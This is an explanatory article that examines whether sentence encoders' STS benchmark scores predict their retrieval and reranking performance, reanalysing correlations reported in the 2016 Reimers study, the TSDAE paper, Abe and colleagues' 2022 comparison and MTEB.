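# Do semantic textual similarity scores predict how well sentence encoders retrieve and rerank?

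## What do STS, retrieval and reranking scores measure?

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence or short passage into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length. Each embedding is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions or more. Training moves texts with related content closer together in this space, so a computer can compare two texts by comparing their positions. Encoders are used in search engines, tools that group documents by subject, and chatbots that look up passages before they answer.

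For roughly a decade, researchers ranked encoders mainly by semantic textual similarity (STS), the agreement between an encoder's similarity scores and human ratings of sentence pairs. Most users want an encoder for something else, such as retrieval (finding the texts relevant to a query in a large collection) or reranking (putting a short list of candidates for a query into a better order). Researchers disagree about whether a good STS score predicts good search results.

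### How an encoder compares two texts

Most recent encoders build on the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector with information from other tokens. The output is one vector per token, commonly 768 numbers long in the smaller models, as Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) note in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*. An encoder needs a single vector for the whole text, so it pools the token vectors, usually by averaging them. Some encoders instead keep only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, or that of the last token.

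Averaging older word vectors, which stayed the same in every sentence, loses word order. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius point out that "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" get identical averages. A transformer's token vectors change with their context, so their average keeps some information about word order.

To compare two texts, one then takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings *u* and *v*:

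$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling the first to (6, 8) does not change the similarity, because it depends only on direction. The highest value is 1, for vectors that point the same way.

The alternative is a cross-encoder, a model that takes both texts together as one input and returns a score for the pair. It can match the texts word by word, which an encoder cannot do because it compresses each text separately. However, a cross-encoder is slower. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that using Google's BERT model as a cross-encoder to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would have taken about 65 hours on one graphics processor of the time, because it would have had to score all 49,995,000 possible pairs. The paper's encoder, made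 by further training BERT, embedded the 10,000 sentences in about 5 seconds and computed the cosines in a hundredth of a second.

An encoder lets a developer embed a collection once, store the vectors, and then embed only the query for each search. Many search systems therefore use an encoder to pick candidates and a cross-encoder to rerank them. Encoders can also rerank, by sorting the candidates by their cosine similarity to the query. The reranking scores discussed below measure how well encoders rerank in this way.

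### Where the STS ratings come from

STS began in 2012 as a pilot task at SemEval, a series of workshops in which teams build systems for the same language problem and compare results. Two sentences drawn at random are almost never related, so Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, took their pairs from existing collections. These held news sentences that other researchers had already matched as possible paraphrases, one-line descriptions of short videos, machine translations next to human reference translations, and definitions from lexical databases. The organizers sampled the news and video pairs at several levels of overlap in spelling to cover the range from unrelated to equivalent.

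Five crowd workers rated each pair of sentences from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the two sentences say the same thing, and a 4 means that they differ only in unimportant details. A 3 means that they are roughly equivalent, but some important information differs or is missing. A 2 means that they are not equivalent but share some details, a 1 that they share only a topic, and a 0 that they have nothing in common. In the organisers' examples, a pair about a bird bathing in the sink and "Birdie" washing itself in the water basin is rated 5, while a pair about a woman playing the violin and a young lady who enjoys listening to the guitar is rated 1. The order of the two sentences doesn't matter. The organisers contrasted this with textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where order matters because a car is a vehicle, but a vehicle need not be a car.

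Before handing the work to crowd workers, the organisers rated 200 pairs themselves, and their scores correlated with one another at 84 to 87%. For the following year's task, Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2013), in *SEM 2013 shared task*, reported that an annotator's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 85% on news headlines, but at only 66% on machine translation output, some of which was hard to understand. These correlations don't show whether the ratings capture what a person searching for something needs.

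The task ran every year until 2017 and kept adding sources, including forum posts, students' answers and tweets paired with news. Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2016) report in *SemEval-2016 Task 1* that the 2016 round drew 119 systems from 43 teams. By then the organisers were using word vectors as well as word overlap to find candidate pairs, and they tried to balance the six rating levels in the final test sets. STS pairs therefore contain far more near-equivalents than ordinary text does, whereas nearly everything in a search collection is irrelevant to any given query.

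In 2017 the organisers focused mostly on Arabic, Spanish and pairs in two languages. They also selected English data from all six years to form a fixed dataset, the STS Benchmark (STS-B), which Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. It holds 8,628 pairs: 4,299 from news, 3,250 from image and video captions and 1,079 from forums. Of these, 5,749 are for training, 1,500 for development and 1,379 for testing. When a paper gives a single STS figure for English, it is often the score on the 1,379 test pairs.

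### From Pearson to Spearman correlation

Scoring an encoder on STS takes three steps. Embed both sentences of every pair, compute the cosine for each pair, and correlate the cosines with the human ratings. For the last step the SemEval organisers used Pearson correlation. With *x* for the ratings and *y* for the system's scores, it is

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{\sigma_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{\sigma_y}\right)$$

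where *n* is the number of pairs, the bars mark averages, and each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around their average. The result runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely the points lie along a straight line. In 2012 the organisers chose it because it was customary. A year later they gave a reason: Pearson correlation takes account of the size of the differences between scores, while Spearman correlation looks only at their order. They added that evaluation remained "an open issue".

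Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych (2016), in *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity*, argued against using Pearson correlation. Their illustration was Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that look very different when plotted but all have a Pearson correlation of 0.816. In one set, a single outlier creates the whole correlation. They also re-ranked the 88 systems from the 2012 contest by Spearman correlation, which moved systems 6.6 places on average and one system 21 places. Reimers and Gurevych then used Spearman for Sentence-BERT, and Spearman correlation on cosine similarity is now the usual STS score for encoders. It suits them because it uses only the order of the scores, and an encoder's cosines do not follow the 0-to-5 scale and may fall in a narrow range.

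Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks in place of values. If no two values tie, the formula shortens to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here are five invented pairs, with invented ratings and cosines.

| Sentence pair | Human rating | Cosine | Rank by rating | Rank by cosine | d² |
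|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is slicing bread. / A man is cutting a loaf into slices. | 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two girls are playing football in a park. / Two girls are playing football. | 4 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The minister resigned on Monday. / The minister offered on Monday to resign. | 3 | 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A boy is cycling to school. / A boy is walking home from school. | 2 | 0.60 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
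| The kettle is boiling. / Shares fell in Tokyo. | 0 | 0.65 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 - (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Pearson correlation on the same numbers is 0.74. If the encoder had given the first pair a cosine of 0.81 instead of 0.95, that pair would still rank first and ρ would stay at 0.8, but Pearson would drop to 0.68.

Papers usually report Spearman correlations multiplied by 100. On the STS-B test set, Reimers and Gurevych measured 46.35 for the plain average of BERT's token vectors, lower than the 58.02 for averaged GloVe word vectors, an older and much simpler method. Sentence-BERT scored 77.03 without training on any STS data. When it was also trained on the STS-B training pairs, it scored 85.35, about three points below a BERT cross-encoder with the same training (88.33).

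### Scoring a search

A retrieval test consists of a collection of texts, a set of queries, and a list of which texts are relevant to each query. The evaluator embeds the texts and queries, sorts the collection by cosine similarity to each query, and checks how high the relevant texts rank. A reranking test does the same with a shortlist prepared in advance. In the passage-reranking data of MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries, that list has 1,000 passages per query. *Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?* (Abe, Yokoi and colleagues, 2022) compares STS with this task and gives "botulinum definition" as a typical query. The query is not a full sentence, and the passage that answers it is many times longer.

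Three measures turn such a sorted list into a number. The simplest is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant text. Its average over all queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_q}$$

Here *Q* is the set of queries. MRR ignores every relevant text after the first. Mean average precision (MAP) counts them all. For one query with *R* relevant texts, average precision is

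$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{text at } k \text{ is relevant}} P(k)$$

where *P(k)* is the share of the top *k* texts that are relevant. MAP is the mean of AP over all queries.

The third measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results, or nDCG@10. Each text in the top ten earns its relevance grade, often just 1 or 0, divided by a discount that grows with its position. Dividing the total by the best total that any ordering could achieve gives a score between 0 and 1:

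$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\text{ideal DCG@10}}$$

The discount varies slightly between papers. Reimers and colleagues divide by log₂(i) from the second position onwards, so the first two positions count equally.

Take a query with three relevant texts in the collection, and an encoder that puts them in positions 2, 4 and 9. The reciprocal rank is 1/2. Average precision is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/9)/3 = 0.44. For nDCG@10, the three texts earn 0.63, 0.43 and 0.30, which makes 1.36. The ideal ordering has them in positions 1, 2 and 3 and earns 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so the score is 0.64. Moving one text up by a single place has very different effects depending on where it happens:

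| Positions of the relevant texts | Reciprocal rank | Average precision | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Spearman correlation gives no extra weight to the top of the ranking. In the five-pair example, the encoder swapped the second and third pairs, and also the fourth and fifth. Each swap added 2 to the sum of squared differences and lowered the correlation by 0.1. In a search, the second swap would seldom matter, because users don't care about the order of useless results. The choice of measure can change how systems rank even on the same data. When Reimers and colleagues applied nDCG to the sentence pairs of the 2012 contest, the ranks of the 88 systems differed from their Spearman ranks by an average of 19.6 places.

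STS and search measures also compare different things. Search measures only compare texts for the same query. STS needs cosines to be comparable across pairs that share no sentence, such as a pair about football and a pair about a minister. In *Just Rank*, Wang, Kuo and Li (2022) think that people also find it harder to compare unrelated pairs. It is easier to decide which of several candidates is closest to "cup" than to say whether one pair of words is more alike than another, unrelated pair.

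### Why STS became the usual test

The founders of the task regarded similarity scores as a means to other ends. Agirre and colleagues expected STS to be useful in machine translation, summarisation and question answering, and Cer and colleagues added semantic search. In 2016 the organisers described textual similarity as "an enabling component" for other applications. Abe and colleagues call STS a surrogate task because it stands in for the many uses that need some notion of similar meaning, on the assumption that a model that does well on STS will do well on those uses too. The 2013 organisers left evaluation on particular applications to future work.

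The competition was also not designed to compare encoders. Any system that returned a score for a pair could enter, and the overall winner in 2017 averaged the scores of four neural networks and three models built on hand-made features such as word overlap. Wang and colleagues describe STS as a contest to find the best STS system, which the field later adopted as a general standard for embeddings.

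Researchers adopted STS largely because it was convenient. The STS-B test set contains at most 2,758 sentences, nearly all of them short, which is fewer than the number of candidate texts for three MS MARCO queries. STS can also be scored directly from cosine similarity, whereas SentEval, the other common toolkit of the late 2010s, required the evaluator to train a classifier on the embeddings for each of its classification tasks, so those results depended partly on the classifier. And because methods with quite different training all reported STS results, a new paper that left them out was hard to compare with earlier ones. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a broad benchmark suite for embeddings, notes that the papers on Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, two of the best-known encoders, tested them only on STS and classification, which didn't establish how well either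 would search.

Reimers and colleagues say that a test has high predictiveness for a task if it ranks systems in much the same order as the task does. One can measure this with Spearman correlation, as in the STS score, but with one data point per encoder instead of one per sentence pair. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means that the STS ranking gives no guidance. Reimers and colleagues also calculate the average number of places by which a system's two ranks differ. If five encoders ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on STS and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 on search, the correlation would be 0.8, as in the sentence-pair example, and four of the five encoders would have moved by one place.

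The question is how closely a ranking of encoders by Spearman score on an STS dataset matches a ranking of the same encoders by nDCG@10, MAP or MRR on a retrieval or reranking task.

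## Where does the claim that STS does not predict retrieval come from?

Papers on text embeddings often take for granted that STS scores are a poor guide to practical use. The evidence comes largely from two studies. In 2016 Reimers and colleagues compared 14 similarity systems on STS and on three practical tasks. In 2021 Kexin Wang, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych introduced TSDAE, a way to train encoders without labelled data, and compared it with other methods on STS and on four other datasets. In both studies, the systems that did best on STS were not the ones that did best on the other tests. Both studies are small, and only part of each concerns search.

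### The 2016 experiment

Reimers and colleagues took their 14 systems from DKPro Similarity, an open-source library of text similarity measures, and scored them on the sentence pairs from the first STS contest in 2012. None of the systems was a transformer encoder, because the transformer did not exist yet. They then used each system in three tasks.

The first was detecting text reuse. It used 95 texts that each answered one of five computer science questions and drew to some degree on a Wikipedia article. A simple classifier turned each system's similarity score into one of four labels, from near copy to no plagiarism. The best system got 70% of the labels right and the worst 43%.

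The other two tasks used articles from the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose journalists usually link each piece to two related ones. In the second task, the systems had to decide whether two articles were related, and accuracy ranged from 48% to 77%. In the third, a system compared an article with a set of others and picked the most similar, which counted as correct if the journalist had linked to it. Accuracy across 100 articles ranged from 6% to 67%. Only the third task involves search, and only the top-ranked article counts toward the score.

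Reimers and colleagues ranked the systems on the STS pairs in 16 different ways and correlated each ranking with the ranking on each task. Besides Pearson, Spearman and nDCG, they used F1, a measure for sorting items into classes. F1 combines precision (the share of the items put in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's items that the system finds). They computed it once for dissimilar pairs, with a score below 1.5 on the 0-to-5 scale, and once for similar pairs, with a score above 3.5. These are the main results:

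| What the systems were ranked by | Text reuse | Related or not | Finding a related article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation on STS | -0.326 | 0.198 | -0.031 |
| Spearman correlation on STS | -0.343 | 0.172 | -0.040 |
| nDCG over all STS pairs | 0.431 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| nDCG over the top 3, 5 and 10 pairs, averaged | 0.504 | 0.380 | 0.338 |
| F1 on dissimilar pairs | 0.497 | 0.717 | 0.611 |
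| F1 on similar pairs | -0.524 | -0.123 | -0.283 |
| Harmonic mean of the two F1 scores | 0.427 | 0.722 | 0.614 |
| Accuracy on text reuse | – | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy on related or not | 0.70 | – | 0.91 |
| Accuracy on finding a related article | 0.82 | 0.91 | – |

Pearson correlation was not a useful guide for any task. One system ranked first on several STS measures but only 6th, 9th and 12th on the three tasks. Another ranked first on all three tasks but between 2nd and 6th on the STS measures.

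On all three tasks in the 2016 paper's experiment, rankings by Spearman correlation were slightly further from the task rankings than those by Pearson. Yet Reimers and Gurevych later cited the paper as their reason for using Spearman with Sentence-BERT, and Muennighoff and colleagues cite it for the same choice in MTEB.

### Which pairs mattered?

Reimers and colleagues reasoned that the most similar pairs should matter most in search, because the order of useless results hardly matters. Wang and colleagues later cited them for the view that similar pairs matter more in applications.

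The experiment supports this only in part. The versions of nDCG that count only the top few pairs predicted all three tasks better than Pearson or Spearman. But F1 on similar pairs was the worst of the 16 measures on every task, and its correlations were all negative. F1 on dissimilar pairs was among the best three on every task and much better than nDCG on the two newspaper tasks.

A possible explanation is that a search system mainly needs to recognise irrelevant texts as irrelevant. To rank a related article first, it must score every unrelated article lower, so it will fail if it gives unrelated texts high scores. F1 on dissimilar pairs penalises such errors but, unlike Spearman correlation, gives no credit for ordering the dissimilar pairs correctly among themselves.

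This is weak evidence, though. The cut-offs of 1.5 and 3.5 were arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges. F1 also depends on where a system's scores fall on the scale, so a system can order the pairs well and still get a poor F1 score. Accuracy with the same lower cut-off had correlations of only -0.277, 0.057 and -0.062 with the three tasks, which is hard to explain if recognising dissimilar pairs is what matters. With 16 measures and three tasks, there were 48 correlations, so a few high ones could be due to chance.

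### How much can 14 systems show?

A correlation computed from a handful of systems is only a rough estimate of what one would find with many. A confidence interval shows how rough. Correlations cannot go beyond -1 or 1, which makes their errors lopsided near the ends, so the usual method first stretches the scale:

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

On the new scale the errors are roughly symmetrical. For a Spearman correlation over *n* systems, their standard size is approximately

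$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

The 95% interval runs from *z* - 1.96 *SE* to *z* + 1.96 *SE*. The last step converts both ends back into correlations:

$$\rho=\frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

For the search task, ρ is -0.031 and *n* is 14, so *z* is -0.031 and the standard error is 0.302. The interval runs from -0.622 to 0.560 on the stretched scale, or from about -0.55 to 0.51 when converted back to ρ. The same steps give -0.74 to 0.26 for text reuse and -0.38 to 0.66 for deciding whether articles are related.

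These intervals are too wide to rule out a true correlation of either 0.5 or -0.5. At 0.5, the system with the better STS score would also be better at search in roughly two out of three random pairs, which would make STS a weak but usable guide. At -0.5, it would be better to choose the system with the lower score. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 on each side of zero would take nearly 100 systems.

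The true uncertainty is probably even larger, because the formula assumes that the systems were drawn independently from a wider population, and these 14 all came from one library. The three tasks also aren't three separate confirmations. Their rankings of the 14 systems correlated with each other at 0.70 to 0.91, so the same quirks of those systems affected all three results.

The experiment supports another of its findings much more firmly, that one practical task predicts another well. The correlation between the two newspaper tasks is 0.91, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.98, which is entirely above the interval for STS and the search task. The two newspaper tasks share a source, but English text reuse also had a correlation of 0.82 with the German search task, which uses different texts and a different kind of judgement.

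This agreement also means that small test sets cannot be the whole reason STS failed. With 95 texts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so systems with similar accuracies could easily swap places by chance. But if chance had dominated the task rankings, they would not have agreed so well with each other. Language is also an unlikely reason, since an English task predicted the German ones. Text length is a more likely one. STS compares single sentences, while all three tasks compare longer texts, and a system may handle one well and the other badly. The experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of the rating task itself, so it cannot show whether an STS test built from longer texts would have done better.

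### The TSDAE comparison

Five years later the field had moved to transformer encoders, and many groups were looking for ways to train them without labelled pairs. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych objected that most of this work used STS as its only test. They tested their own method and its rivals on four more datasets:

- AskUbuntu is a reranking task. Given a question from a technical support forum, the encoder must reorder a list of candidate questions so that similar ones come first.
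- CQADupStack is a retrieval task, in which the encoder searches a larger pool of forum questions for duplicates.
- SciDocs is a reranking task with scientific papers. The encoder sees only titles and must favour papers related to the first one, for instance because one cites the other or because the same readers viewed both.
- TwitterPara contains pairs of tweets, and the encoder's similarity scores should be higher for paraphrases than for other pairs.

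The TSDAE paper reports eight methods' scores on STS-B and their averages over these four datasets. Three of the methods show the disagreement clearly. SimCSE trains an encoder to place two slightly different embeddings of the same sentence close together, TSDAE trains it to rebuild a damaged sentence from the embedding, and masked language modelling trains it to guess hidden words.

| Method | STS-B | Average over the four datasets |
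|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 73.8 | 50.6 |
| TSDAE | 66.0 | 55.2 |
| Masked language modelling | 47.3 | 52.9 |

SimCSE scores 7.8 points higher than TSDAE on STS-B but 4.6 points lower on average across the other datasets. Masked language modelling has by far the lowest STS-B score of the three, yet it also beats SimCSE on that average. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between STS-B score and average score on the other datasets is about -0.05.

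Wang, Reimers and Gurevych gave three possible reasons: STS sentences need no domain knowledge, similar pairs are far more common in STS than in practice, and STS scores give ordering dissimilar pairs as much weight as ordering similar ones. The third is hard to reconcile with the good results for F1 on dissimilar pairs in 2016, unless recognising dissimilar pairs is treated as different from ordering them.

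The correlation of -0.05 is based on only eight methods, so its 95% interval runs from about -0.73 to 0.68, and the formula for the interval is less reliable with so small a sample. The comparison also has more specific problems that affect what the correlation means.

### Two columns, different models

Wang, Reimers and Gurevych trained the unsupervised methods on Wikipedia sentences for the STS column. For the other column, they trained a separate encoder on unlabelled text from each target domain, such as forum questions for AskUbuntu. The SimCSE encoder that scored 73.8 is therefore a different model from the SimCSE encoders whose scores average 50.6.

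The comparison tests whether a training method that does well on STS after training on Wikipedia also does well in other domains after training on text from those domains. This may well matter to a researcher who plans to train an encoder on a company's own documents, but most users download a finished encoder and want to know whether its STS score predicts how well that same encoder will search. They can't tell from the two columns, since a method's rank could change between them just because it gains more than its rivals from training on text in the target domain.

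Another problem is that the row for masked language modelling probably shows scores for BERT without any further training. BERT's original training used masked language modelling, partly on Wikipedia. Kim, Yoo and Lee (2021), in *Self-Guided Contrastive Learning for BERT Sentence Representations*, tested BERT without further training on seven STS datasets, using the average of its token vectors. Their seven scores, including 47.29 on STS-B, match those the TSDAE paper gives for masked language modelling. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because even small differences in set-up change such scores. For example, Reimers and Gurevych's STS-B score for the same kind of average is about a point lower.

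So the row seems to combine the STS score of BERT as Google released it with the task average of BERT models trained further on each target domain. Without that further training, BERT averages 46.3 on the four datasets, 6.6 points lower. Using that figure, so that both numbers describe the same model, raises the rank correlation over the eight methods from about -0.05 to about 0.45, with an interval from -0.41 to 0.89.

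Neither the original correlation nor the corrected one deserves much weight, because changing one row out of eight moved the estimate from no correlation to a moderate positive one. The other unsupervised methods also still have different training text in the two columns. Later results suggest that the corrected row is at least realistic. Muennighoff and colleagues used MTEB to test untuned BERT and the version of SimCSE that needs no labelled data. SimCSE scored higher on STS (74.33 against 54.36), and it also scored higher on reranking (46.47 against 43.44) and retrieval (20.29 against 10.59).

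Even a single model's STS score can vary with how its token vectors are turned into a sentence embedding. Kim and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with BERT, taking the vectors from different layers, and got STS-B scores from 16.71 to 63.19 without changing the model. BERT's place in a ranking of eight methods can therefore depend on a choice unrelated to training.

### What the four datasets have in common

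The average over the four datasets also hides disagreements between them. The comparison included two contrastive methods, SimCSE and Contrastive Tension, which pull matching embeddings together and push others apart. Masked language modelling beats both on SciDocs but loses to both on the two forum datasets, AskUbuntu and CQADupStack, so its lead over SimCSE in the average must come from the scientific papers and the tweets. SimCSE's lead on the forum datasets is consistent with its STS score, and one of those datasets is the only real retrieval test of the four.

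TwitterPara involves judging whether two tweets are paraphrases. This is close to STS, although the language is different, and it is not a search task. TwitterPara makes up a quarter of an average that later papers have cited as evidence about practical use in general.

The remaining three datasets cover only one kind of search, matching a question with other questions or a title with other titles. None of them tests matching a short query with a much longer passage, as MS MARCO requires. The same distinction appears in the documentation of sentence-transformers, the open-source library that grew out of Sentence-BERT. Its page on *Unsupervised Learning* describes the TSDAE paper as comparing methods on "sentence embedding tasks" and refers readers to a later paper, on a method called GPL, for a comparison on semantic search.

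Wang, Reimers and Gurevych chose the settings for TSDAE by its performance on STS-B. This makes its lower STS score more striking, because the tuning should have favoured it there. But STS also helped them choose between versions of TSDAE, and the version they chose did best on the other datasets. STS may be more useful for choosing between versions of one method than for comparing methods that work in quite different ways. The eight scores cannot settle this, because they include only one version of TSDAE.

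The clearest evidence in the paper is the reversal between TSDAE and SimCSE, which does not depend on the doubtful row and has large gaps in both directions. It shows that a training method can score lower on STS and still give better results on other tasks after training on the target domain. This is a good reason not to use STS as the only test, but much weaker support for the general claim that the two kinds of score are unrelated.

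### How the claim spread

Later papers stated the conclusion more broadly than the experiments allow. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier studies had found "little or negative correlation" between similarity tests and downstream tasks, the tasks people use embeddings for. They cited the TSDAE paper and earlier work on word embeddings.

Their own illustration compares six types of embedding on STS-B and on two tasks that ask whether a film review is positive or negative. Embeddings that rank higher on STS-B do tend to rank lower on the review tasks, with rank correlations of about -0.66 and -0.60. Two of the six add a step to BERT that spreads its embeddings more evenly through the space. This raises BERT's STS-B score from 47.29 to about 72, but lowers its accuracy on one of the review tasks from 85% to between 80% and 81%.

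This is a good example of a change that helps on STS and hurts elsewhere, but the task has little to do with search. A classifier uses whatever in the embedding separates praise from criticism, whether or not two reviews of the same film lie close together. The same is true of most of the ten downstream tasks in the paper, none of which is a retrieval task. One is called TREC, after a well-known series of retrieval contests, but the task here is to classify questions by the type of answer they call for.

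Wang and colleagues' larger experiment with word embeddings doesn't fit the phrase "little or negative" either. They correlated nine word similarity tests with the ten tasks, and all 90 correlations were positive, ranging from 1.7 to 81.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Their proposed replacement, which tests whether an embedding's nearest neighbours are the right ones, was a better predictor on most tasks. Their results therefore suggest that similarity tests predict performance less well than is possible, but not that they predict nothing. The experiment also used word embeddings rather than sentence encoders, and the tasks were still classification.

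OpenAI's *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) reports models that beat earlier work on search and classification but did worse than the best earlier methods on sentence similarity benchmarks. The researchers suggested that their models might not suit the definition of similarity those benchmarks use. They asked whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar, which has no obvious answer because the sentences share a structure and a verb but describe unrelated things.

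This result shows again that high search scores do not require record STS scores. However, it concerns only one family of models, and an STS score below the best can still be good. Estimating a correlation requires both scores for many models, and according to the paper, earlier work on embedding search had not reported sentence similarity results at all. Researchers had mostly tested search encoders and STS encoders on different tasks, which left little data on how the two scores were related.

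By the end of 2022, the claim seemed to be accepted without argument. In the introduction to MTEB, Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that STS is "known to poorly correlate with other real-world use cases", citing the OpenAI paper and the TSDAE paper. The OpenAI paper tested one family of models, and the TSDAE paper tested eight methods with different training text in each column of results. The sources are also not fully independent, because Nils Reimers co-wrote the 2016 study, the TSDAE paper and MTEB. MTEB also reported STS, reranking and retrieval averages side by side for 31 encoders, which the earlier work had not done.

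## How closely do the two scores move together across many models?

Around the time MTEB came out, Abe and colleagues published a comparison of 23 similarity models. For search, they measured a rank correlation of 0.83 between STS-B and MS MARCO reranking, although their paper's title assumes that sentence similarity benchmarks fail to predict performance in applications. That correlation is far higher than any between overall STS scores and search in the 2016 or TSDAE comparisons. In MTEB's table, the correlation between STS and retrieval is 0.41, but it ranges from below zero to above 0.8 depending on which subset of the models is used.

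### The 23 models of 2022

Abe and colleagues chose a very mixed group:

- two methods that represent a text by counts of its words
- six that combine word vectors, by averaging them or by taking the largest value in each position
- two that average the token vectors of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model, without further training
- seven trained sentence encoders: three from the Sentence-BERT family, two versions of SimCSE and two of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder
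- six versions of BERTScore, which matches the token vectors of one text with those of the other

BERTScore is not a sentence encoder, because it never reduces a text to a single vector.

The first application was MS MARCO reranking, scored by MRR. They left out two of the word-vector methods because of the computation required, so the figure of 0.83 is based on 21 models. The second application was machine translation evaluation, in which a model compares a translated news sentence with a human reference translation and does well if its scores correlate with human ratings of the translations. The rank correlation with STS-B was only 0.40.

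The formula used above for the 2016 study gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.94 for search and -0.03 to 0.71 for translation. STS was therefore clearly informative about search for this mix of models. At a correlation of 0.83, the model with the better STS score is also the better reranker in roughly four out of five pairs.

BERTScore may account for much of the weak correlation on translation. The best Sentence-BERT model scored 0.86 on STS-B, while BERTScore with a large RoBERTa model scored 0.55. On translation, BERTScore did better, with 0.76 to Sentence-BERT's 0.66. A translation and its reference often share most of their words, which probably favours a method that matches tokens. Six of the 23 models match tokens, so the correlation for sentence encoders alone could be quite different.

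### Length, vocabulary and fine distinctions

Abe and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the mismatch between STS and the applications, starting with length. They drew sets of MS MARCO passages in different length bands, from 10–49 words up to 40–79 words, and recalculated the correlation for each. The correlation showed no trend for search, but for translation it fell as the sentences became longer and less like those in STS.

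The search result doesn't rule out an effect of length. A set of passages as short as STS sentences could not be built, and the data were grouped by passage length alone, so most comparisons were still between a very short query and a much longer text. The test shows only that somewhat longer or shorter passages make little difference.

Search performance correlated more strongly with STS scores when the STS data covered more of the vocabulary in the queries and passages. The correlation was 0.851 on the 100 query-passage pairs with the highest share of words that also occur in the STS data (nearly 99% on average) and 0.673 on the 100 pairs with the lowest share.

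The correlation over the full data was 0.83, so familiar vocabulary added almost nothing, and the difference comes from the pairs with unfamiliar words. Those pairs probably also cover more specialised subjects, so the test can't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of subject matter. One hundred pairs is also a small sample. On translation, the two correlations were 0.272 and 0.276, both well below the 0.40 for the full data, which suggests that noise in small samples can weaken these correlations considerably.

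Abe and colleagues ran the third test, on fine distinctions, only for translation because MS MARCO passages are either relevant or not. They split the STS pairs by human rating and ranked the models separately on each band. Rankings on pairs rated above 3 agreed well with the translation rankings, but rankings on low-rated pairs had correlations with them near zero or below. Reimers and colleagues found the opposite for search in 2016, when performance on dissimilar pairs was the better guide. But the tasks differ, since nearly every translation is close in meaning to its reference and a model has to tell good matches from slightly worse ones.

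Abe and colleagues left it to later work to establish whether any of these factors causes the mismatch.

### What MTEB's table shows

Muennighoff and colleagues report averages for 31 models on the English part of MTEB as it stood in 2022. The STS average covers ten datasets: STS-B, SICK-R, the biomedical set BIOSSES, and the SemEval sets from 2012 to 2017 and from 2022. The retrieval average covers the 15 datasets in BEIR, an earlier search benchmark, scored by nDCG@10. The reranking average covers four datasets scored by MAP: AskUbuntu, SciDocs, a set of duplicate Stack Overflow questions, and a set of news recommendations.

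These rank correlations follow from the averages in their table:

| Models included | Number | STS and retrieval | STS and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| All except those with an STS average below 65 | 26 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| The ten with the highest STS averages | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| The ten with the highest averages over all MTEB tasks | 10 | -0.65 | 0.08 |

Across all 31 models, the 95% interval for the correlation with STS scores is 0.05 to 0.67 for retrieval and 0.32 to 0.81 for reranking. The higher correlation for reranking makes sense because three of the four reranking datasets match questions with questions or titles with titles, which is close to what STS tests.

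The drop from 0.41 to 0.03 comes from removing five models. They are two sets of averaged word vectors, BERT without further training, LASER2 (made for matching translations) and SPECTER (made for scientific papers). All five are also among the nine worst at retrieval. Among the remaining 26, the STS ranking is almost unrelated to the retrieval ranking.

### Why a correlation shrinks among close competitors

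Statisticians call this range restriction, a familiar problem in research on entrance exams. Suppose scores on two tests lie around a sloping line, with some scatter. If we keep only the candidates in a narrow range of the first test, the scatter stays as large as before, but the remaining piece of the line is short. The correlation falls because the scatter is now larger relative to the trend, even though the relation between the tests is the same.

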